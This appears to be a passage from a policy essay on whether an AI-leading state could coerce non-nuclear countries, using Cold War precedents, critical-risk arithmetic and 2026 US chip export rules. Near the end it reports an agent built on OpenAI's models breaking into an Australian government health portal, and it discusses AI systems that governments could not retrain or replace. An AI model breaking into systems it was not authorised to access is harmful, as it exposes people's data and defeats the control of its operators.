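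Winter-Levy points out that it is unclear whether AI will favour attackers over defenders. Power cuts alone do not make a government give in, but attackers can hide their role. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a campaign of small, deniable attacks that slowly damage a rival's industry. Outside powers find it easier to ignore an unexplained blackout than tanks in a capital.

An AI leader could also withhold AI itself. Segal warns in *The AI Balance of Power* that technology companies could cut weaker states off from models, data or computing power in a dispute over taxes or regulation. Governments have already used this kind of dependence as leverage. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week, and resumed on the day Kyiv accepted an American ceasefire proposal. A country whose army, tax office and hospitals all ran on foreign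 AI would lose even more from a cutoff.

The AI leader would also depend on some other states. Forethought, a British research group, points out that the United States needs chips and chip-making equipment from "middle powers" such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It advises them to bargain for equal access to the best models and, if Washington refuses, to be willing to supply China instead. Yugoslavia similarly gained aid after 1948 because it could turn to the West. But the strategy works only for states that have something the AI leader needs, and most non-nuclear states make no advanced chips.

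Forethought also advises middle powers to keep a nuclear second-strike capability, but of the countries it has in mind, only Britain and France have one.

Economic dependence could go well beyond AI. Forethought describes an extreme case in which the United States produces 99 per cent of the world's output. It says this might not happen because companies need factories, workers and local knowledge to make money from AI, most of which are outside the United States, and because competition between AI companies may keep prices low.

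Winter-Levy calls the record of sanctions against nuclear-armed states very mixed, but Suez shows that they can work when the target's survival is not at stake. Britain had nuclear weapons in November 1956 and still gave way when it needed American oil and money. Nuclear weapons therefore do not protect even their owners from economic pressure on lesser matters, and a state without them cannot count on another state's weapons even when its survival is at stake.

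Political influence might make open force unnecessary. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after the intelligence services reported a coordinated online campaign for the leading candidate. It is still disputed how many votes the campaign changed. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, advanced AI will probably be very effective at persuading ordinary people, but leaders with trustworthy AI advisers of their own could resist its persuasion. A non-nuclear state that had to rent its AI advisers from the AI leader would have less reason to trust them.

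In Poland, Jaruzelski had suppressed the opposition himself, as an invading army would have. An AI leader that could identify, fund and promote cooperative politicians would have more people like him to choose from.

Military force could also become cheaper. The savings Pimpale expects in satellites and missiles would apply equally to conventional weapons, which an attacker could use against a small country without having to destroy everything at once. Segal reports that the American armed forces were using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to support operations against Iran, which has no nuclear weapons. This use does not show that AI made the operations cheaper or more successful.

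Occupying a country is a different task from striking it, and fear of popular resistance helped to keep Soviet troops out of Poland. An AI leader would have less to fear from such resistance if AI-guided drones and surveillance could do the work of occupying soldiers, but nobody has yet shown that they can.

As a last line of defence, Forethought would have the AI leader build systems that refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. *Demonstrating Restraint* similarly discusses writing other states' sovereignty into the rules that govern a model's behaviour. Unlike a second-strike capability, this could protect a state with no nuclear weapons. But Forethought acknowledges that a binding version would have to stop the AI leader's government from retraining or replacing the system, which amounts to permanently giving up political and military power to AI. A version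 the government could reverse would protect other countries only as long as the government chose to keep it.

### How large AI leads are now

Pimpale puts the American lead over China at about seven months and says it could easily reverse. He thinks the leading companies are close together largely because researchers change jobs and take secrets with them. The lead could grow if governments began to guard those secrets, or if the best AI sped up the development of its successors.

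A seven-month lead is much shorter than the two to five years Pimpale thinks a country would need to prepare a disarming strike, and the preparation would begin only once the lead was large enough. China would have time to notice the satellites and interceptors going up. If progress accelerates, a lead of seven months can still be serious, because it would then mean a larger difference in ability.

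Computing power is much less evenly spread. According to Segal, the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing performance in May 2025 and China had 15 per cent, which left about a tenth for everyone else. In 2024 American developers produced 40 notable models, Chinese developers 15 and European developers three. American private investment in AI that year exceeded $109 billion.

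These figures describe who can build the best AI, but a country can also buy access to it or download a published model. A non-nuclear state that can buy the newest American or Chinese system may be barely behind in the AI it can use. If it loses that access, it falls back on published models. Pimpale expects Russia to be in this position by the mid-2030s, with models several years behind the best, because it will not let its armed forces depend on a foreign supplier. Forethought sees signs in how Mythos was handled that even friendly countries' access to the best models is under threat.

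## Whether rival powers would leave non-nuclear states to an AI leader

Russia's and China's nuclear weapons would protect other countries from an AI leader only if Moscow or Beijing chose to risk war for those countries. In the Cold War cases, the rival power rarely took that risk. It stood aside when it feared nuclear war, had made no promises to the target state, would have had to fire first, and had less at stake than the intervening power. By 1968, Soviet leaders had come to expect Western restraint.

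These conditions might not all hold for an AI leader. Some depend on which country leads, and others on where the target state is and what the leader wants from it.

### Which Cold War conditions would still hold

Fear of nuclear war would restrain a rival power much as it did after 1949, unless the AI leader had found a way to disarm that rival. The same fear would restrain the AI leader wherever the rival had soldiers, as it restrained Kennedy over Cuba.

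Whether a rival has promised to defend the target depends heavily on which country leads in AI. If the United States leads, the rivals are China and Russia. China's only formal defence treaty is with North Korea, which already has nuclear weapons, and Russia has promised to defend North Korea, Belarus and a few other former Soviet republics. Almost no non-nuclear state under American pressure could therefore call on a nuclear-armed protector. An American guarantee doesn't help an ally when the United States itself is applying the pressure, as it has to Denmark over Greenland. If China leads, some three dozen states in Europe and the Pacific have an American guarantee.

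To defend Hungary or Czechoslovakia, Western troops would have had to attack Soviet soldiers. An AI leader that cut a country off from its models or disrupted its power grid might have no soldiers there. A rival could then send engineers, equipment and access to its own AI, much as the United States and Britain flew coal into West Berlin, and the AI leader would have to decide whether to attack them. But the rival would need spare computing power. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He had an interest in saying so, but China is short of advanced chips.

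Moscow cared more about Hungary than Washington did, largely because Hungary was close to Soviet territory and belonged to the Soviet bloc. An AI leader would similarly care more than its rivals about countries near home, but it would lose that advantage near a rival's border. China would probably risk more for Vietnam or Kazakhstan than for Peru.

States do not yet have settled expectations about coercion with AI. In Europe, the expectation of restraint took about a decade to form, and in the meantime Stalin misjudged what the Americans would do in Korea. An AI leader that acted before such expectations formed could misjudge its rivals in the same way.

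Other crises would probably matter as little as they did in 1956 and 1968, though they might affect when an AI leader chose to act.

### The case for a free hand

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that introduced the idea of deterring AI projects by sabotage, distinguishes two levels of military advantage. The lower level, "subnuclear dominance", would let a state subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence, using weapons such as advanced drones or a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. The higher level, a "strategic monopoly", would let a state overturn the nuclear balance and do as it liked with its rivals.

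"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that rivals would sabotage a state's bid for a strategic monopoly through AI. But an AI leader could deliberately stop short of threatening other powers' nuclear deterrents, and it would still have more than enough power to coerce a non-nuclear country like Hungary.

Russia and China did no more than protest when the Americans seized Maduro, so they would hardly risk more over a series of blackouts or a sudden loss of AI services.

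AI-backed coercion might also never present a clear moment for resistance. Delaney raises this problem for a China that wants to stop American AI development, since the United States could enlarge its data centres and training runs too gradually for any single step to seem worth attacking. An AI leader could likewise begin with a security agreement covering a small country's data centres, then ask for a veto over their customers, and later for changes to the laws that govern them. In Budapest, by contrast, everyone knew on the morning of 4 November that the Soviet army had attacked.

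Delaney answers that a threat can deter even if its trigger isn't precisely defined. NATO has never announced exactly what would lead an ally to shoot down a Russian aircraft, but Russia still flies more cautiously than it would if nobody ever responded. This works because NATO patrols its members' airspace. A country with no ally has nobody who watches for small violations and has to decide how to respond.

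The argument that rivals would leave a state to the AI leader is therefore strongest when the state has no alliances, lies near the leader, and has little that a rival needs. Much of Latin America fits that description if the United States leads.

### Why Hungary and Czechoslovakia may be poor guides

The Soviet Union was not the technological leader in either crisis. In 1956 the United States had a large nuclear lead and stood aside anyway. Moscow could act freely because its army was nearby and it was more willing to run risks, so neither case shows that a technological lead gives a country a free hand. An AI leader with no troops near the target could be in Eisenhower's position, with a great advantage it could not use where it wanted to.

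American interventions in the Caribbean are a closer match, because the leader in technology was also the intervening power. But Guatemala, the Dominican Republic and Venezuela were within easy reach of American forces. In Cuba, where Soviet troops arrived first, the United States used its lead to get the missiles out but did not remove Castro.

Moscow was also restoring control over countries that had been in its sphere for years. Rival powers took greater risks when a leader tried to change an existing arrangement, as Stalin did in Berlin and Khrushchev did by putting missiles in Cuba. An AI leader that demanded new powers over independent countries would also be changing an existing arrangement, at least outside a region it already dominated.

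Trade could make this difference less clear. If a state had relied on the AI leader's systems for years, a rival might already regard it as part of the leader's sphere, which would then have grown without a crisis.

A more serious objection is that rivals could lose more and more by giving way to an AI leader. Washington lost little when the Soviet army crushed the Hungarian revolution, because Hungary was already in the Soviet bloc and holding it did not make Moscow steadily stronger. Data centres, chips and energy could make an AI leader steadily stronger. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that economic power may come to depend on advanced chips, since AI agents running on them could do the work of a skilled labour force. Segal warns that if the best models still need enormous computing power and also help to build their successors, the gap between the AI powers and everyone else could widen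 until no one could close it.

American officials used a similar argument to justify the war in Vietnam. They feared that one communist victory would lead to the next, but after 1975 communism spread only to Laos and Cambodia. The AI version of the argument concerns computing power, which can be measured. By Segal's figures, if the United States took over every data centre outside China, its share of the world's AI computing performance would rise from 75 to 85 per cent. One ordinary country would add a small fraction of that increase.

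The same data centres could matter more to China. If Chinese companies rented a fifth of the computing power outside the two countries, that would add 2 points to China's own 15, also an increase of about 13 per cent. Losing that fifth would therefore hurt China about as much, proportionally, as gaining the whole tenth would help the United States.

So the argument about growing losses is strong for a few places that the AI industry can't easily do without, such as Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print them. The argument is much weaker for a country with a handful of data centres, unless a rival's companies depend on them.

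An AI leader might also see little point in coercion. Delaney notes that even a state certain to win a confrontation could lose more than it gained, because the conflict would disrupt trade and divert resources from its own growth. A small country could not impose such losses alone, but bullying one supplier might worry the others.

### A demand for control of data centres

Suppose a country without nuclear weapons or allies has cheap hydroelectric power and several large data centres that foreign companies rent. Some of these companies are from a rival of the AI leader that has nuclear weapons. The AI leader demands the right to decide who may use the data centres and hints that the country's banks and power grid may suffer if it refuses. How much risk of general war should the rival accept to stop this?

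Under the critical-risk formula, resisting is worthwhile for the rival only if the probability of general war is below (B − C) / (B − W), where B is the value to the rival of resisting successfully, C is the value of standing aside and W is the value of general war. Suppose B is 0, since success would leave the rival where it was, and W is −1,000.

If the rival loses its access once and suffers no further harm, C might be −10. The critical risk is then

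10 / 1,000 = 1 per cent,

which is the same as in the earlier example for Hungary.

Now suppose that the AI leader uses the computers to improve its AI, and that the rival's loss starts at 10 in the first year and grows by half each year. Over five years the rival loses

10 + 15 + 22.5 + 33.75 + 50.625 = 131.875,

or about 132. The critical risk rises to 132/1,000, or about 13 per cent. If the loss stayed at 10 a year without growing, the total would be 50 and the critical risk 5 per cent. So part of the difference comes from counting five years instead of one, and the rest comes from the compounding.

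Much of this depends on how far ahead leaders look. If they gave each year only 70 per cent of the weight of the year before, they would value the compounding loss at about 55, and their limit would fall to 5.5 per cent. It also depends on whether a rival believes it can catch up, because a government that does will not expect its losses to compound for long. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough behind to believe this, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage an AI leader, because Russia has no other way to compete.

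The rival may also doubt that resistance would work. If it succeeds with probability s when war does not follow, and otherwise leaves the rival no better off than standing aside, the critical risk becomes

s(B − C) / [s(B − C) + (C − W)].

With a one-in-five chance of success, the compounding case gives 26.4 / (26.4 + 868), or about 3 per cent.

The AI leader, too, should accept only a limited risk. If it gains exactly what the rival loses and gets nothing by backing down, that limit is 132/1,132, or about 12 per cent, in the compounding case.

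| Rival's loss over five years | Total | Rival's limit | Rival's limit if resistance works one time in five | AI leader's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, once | 10 | 1% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 10 every year | 50 | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| 10, growing by half each year | 132 | 13% | 3% | 12% |

The numbers are invented, but the comparison is useful. In the Hungarian example, Moscow would accept a risk of about 21 per cent and Washington only 1 per cent, because Moscow was defending something it already held. Here the two limits are nearly equal when resistance is sure to work, so the AI leader has no such advantage in resolve. If losses compound, both sides should accept much larger risks. The AI leader would be less free to act, but the crisis would be more like the Cuban missile crisis than Hungary.

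The AI leader could avoid such a crisis by dividing its demand into ten smaller ones, each a loss of 13 to the rival. A rival that judged each demand separately would accept a risk of only 1.3 per cent to resist it, and might stand aside all ten times, though it would have accepted a risk of 13 per cent to resist the whole demand at once.

Even a rival that resisted the AI leader might not protect the target state. It would care about the state's computers rather than the people living near them, and it could keep the AI leader from using those computers by wrecking the data centres or cutting their cables. It could also demand control of data centres in its own neighbourhood as compensation, which would offset some of the AI leader's gain without a war but deprive a second non-nuclear state of its freedom of action.

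### The American rule of November 2026

The United States has already claimed part of the power in this example, without threatening force. On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department published a rule on exports of advanced AI chips and servers. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send this equipment to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies more computing power than roughly 750 of Nvidia's H200 chips provide. The department counts linked data centres together so that a company cannot avoid the rule by spreading its machines around.

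Most exports of such equipment to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand also need a licence, whoever the customer is. None of the five has nuclear weapons. The department said it would watch for countries that tolerated evasion and might restrict imports from them or further limit their access to American technology.

In the Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, the technology analyst Ryan Fedasiuk calls the rule a major departure. Commerce Department lawyers had concluded in the mid-2000s that the department had no authority over computing power abroad. To explain why the countries matter to China, Fedasiuk points to the White House's statement that the Chinese AI company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on servers in Thailand. He thinks the rule's effect will depend on enforcement.

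Singapore responded cautiously at first, saying, "We are studying the details" (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*). China stood to lose computing power that its companies were using to build advanced models, but Xi still received Trump in Shenzhen that week.

On 20 November Trump went further and threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres overseas. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Trump had not yet discussed the idea with his officials. He said he would not allow a proposed data centre in Finland, a NATO ally.

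Export licences are a much milder form of pressure than an invasion, since a government can refuse American conditions and go without American chips. But the rule shows that an AI leader may be able to decide who uses a foreign data centre just by controlling the supply of equipment. It would need to threaten the country only if the equipment was already there or came from someone else.

### What a threatened state could do

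Segal writes that middle powers, including the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea, hope to gain an advantage in some part of the AI industry, such as chips, energy or talent, and that using AI widely will matter as much as inventing it. He doubts that they can realistically have full control over their own AI, and thinks this is even less realistic for poorer countries. In January 2026 the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum that countries negotiate from weakness when they deal with a dominant power one at a time. His warning applies to the data-centre example, because the AI leader could play separate hosts off against one another.

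#### Alliances

A guarantee from a nuclear power would help most, but a state has to obtain it before the crisis, as Cuba did and Hungary did not. Inviting in a rival power's forces could also provoke the attack the state wants to prevent.

The guarantee would have to cover more than invasion. NATO has held since 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger its mutual defence clause, but it decides case by case. An alliance is unlikely to go to war over a withdrawn software licence. Its members could instead promise to share computing power with any member that lost access, which would be more credible than a promise to fight.

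#### Joint AI projects

Several middle powers could build AI together, but even if every country outside the United States and China pooled its computing power, the group would have about two thirds as much as China and less than a seventh as much as the United States, by Segal's figures. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026) quotes Trump as saying that in AI "there really is no third place", which is only somewhat exaggerated.

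Such a group could not win the AI race, but it might not need to. A model somewhat behind the best could keep hospitals and ministries running if the AI leader cut off their access, and would make the threat of a cutoff less frightening. Time is a greater problem, since Airbus, a common template for such projects, took more than thirty years to overtake Boeing in deliveries. A joint project would also need chips, and most of these are American designs that Washington can refuse to license.

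#### Nuclear weapons

A state could try to build its own nuclear deterrent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw on three months' notice, but making usable weapons and protecting them from a first strike takes much longer, and the state is most exposed until it has done both. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Washington seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. An AI leader would probably be better than any of these governments at finding hidden facilities.

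A new arsenal would also be small, and so among the easiest to destroy. Even if it survived, it would protect the country's territory but not its access to chips or models. Few states could accept those risks. The states best able to build a bomb quickly, such as Japan and South Korea, already have an American security guarantee, which they might lose by trying.

#### Early alignment

A weak state could instead choose a side while the AI powers were still competing for partners and bargain for guaranteed access to their systems. It would have less to offer once one of them had pulled far ahead.

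Finland made a bargain of this kind in 1948, when it signed a treaty with Moscow promising to resist any attack on the Soviet Union through Finnish territory. It stayed out of NATO and kept its elections and its market economy. But the arrangement also limited its domestic politics, and in 1958 Soviet economic and diplomatic pressure brought down a Finnish government that Moscow disliked.

Dubček's loyalty to the Warsaw Pact did not save him. A state that aligns early with an AI leader is safer if the leader mainly wants to keep rivals out of the state's data centres and does not care who governs it. But the state cannot be sure that the leader's aims will stay the same, and leaving will become harder the longer it relies on the leader's systems.

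States also need no one's permission to make coercion less rewarding. They can keep backup systems that run without foreign AI, protect their power grids and, as Yugoslavia did after 1968, plan for popular resistance. These preparations would not stop a determined AI leader but might make a less determined one hesitate, as Moscow did over Poland.

### The US–China dialogue and a possible division

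In late September 2026 the United States and China announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House expected it to meet by November. If the two leading AI powers used it to agree on which countries each would influence, those countries might face a situation similar to Europe's in the 1950s.

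The US-China talks on AI have so far been about accidents. Bessent proposed to Chinese officials a system for reporting AI incidents, and Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, notes that chip export controls were not part of the talks. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology, told VOA that one likely reason for an alert would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents. Before the November talks, Bessent listed human control and better testing of advanced models among the other aims, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

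Trump said after returning from Shenzhen that he and Xi had agreed to "some joint guardrails", but gave no details. Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. That wording leaves out most of what an AI leader might do to a small country, since few people would call a blackout or the loss of a cloud service a major military operation.

An open division into spheres of influence would be much harder to arrange. Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the three issued a peace declaration that did not mention the wars in Ukraine or Iran, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, finds too little in the text to call it a division into spheres. Xi told Trump that the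 United States must "do the right thing" over Taiwan, which suggests they had not settled the most important question between them.

The meeting alarmed other governments anyway. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that "a Yalta format" would not bring peace. Putin replied that the Yalta conference had only "codified the existing reality" and that today's leaders would also have to accept the facts on the ground, which is roughly how a tacit concession works. American presidents still face criticism at home for seeming to agree with this view. Senator Charles Schumer called the summit "a historic embarrassment", much as critics had attacked Ford over Helsinki.

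A tacit division is easier to imagine, and the incident channel, which would carry urgent messages about AI, could make one slightly more likely. The AI leader could use it to send a rival the kind of assurance that Dobrynin gave Johnson on the night of the 1968 invasion. The rival could also use it to send a warning, as Rusk warned Dobrynin over Romania. By reducing the danger of a misunderstanding, the channel would make coercion safer for the leader and resistance safer for the rival, so its overall effect on a third state is hard to predict.

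Competition over the same countries is a stronger obstacle to dividing them. The American export rule took effect on the day of the three-way summit and targeted Chinese companies in South-East Asia, the region where China would most want Washington to defer to it. If computing power does compound, an even division would not stay even, and whichever side fell behind would want to reopen it. A tacit division seems more likely if progress slows and each government concludes that it cannot overtake or shut out the other.

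Other countries already have reason to want a place in these talks. Australia said in 2026 that an agent built on OpenAI's models had broken into a government health data portal. An agreement between Washington and Beijing to warn each other about such incidents would not oblige either to warn Australia.
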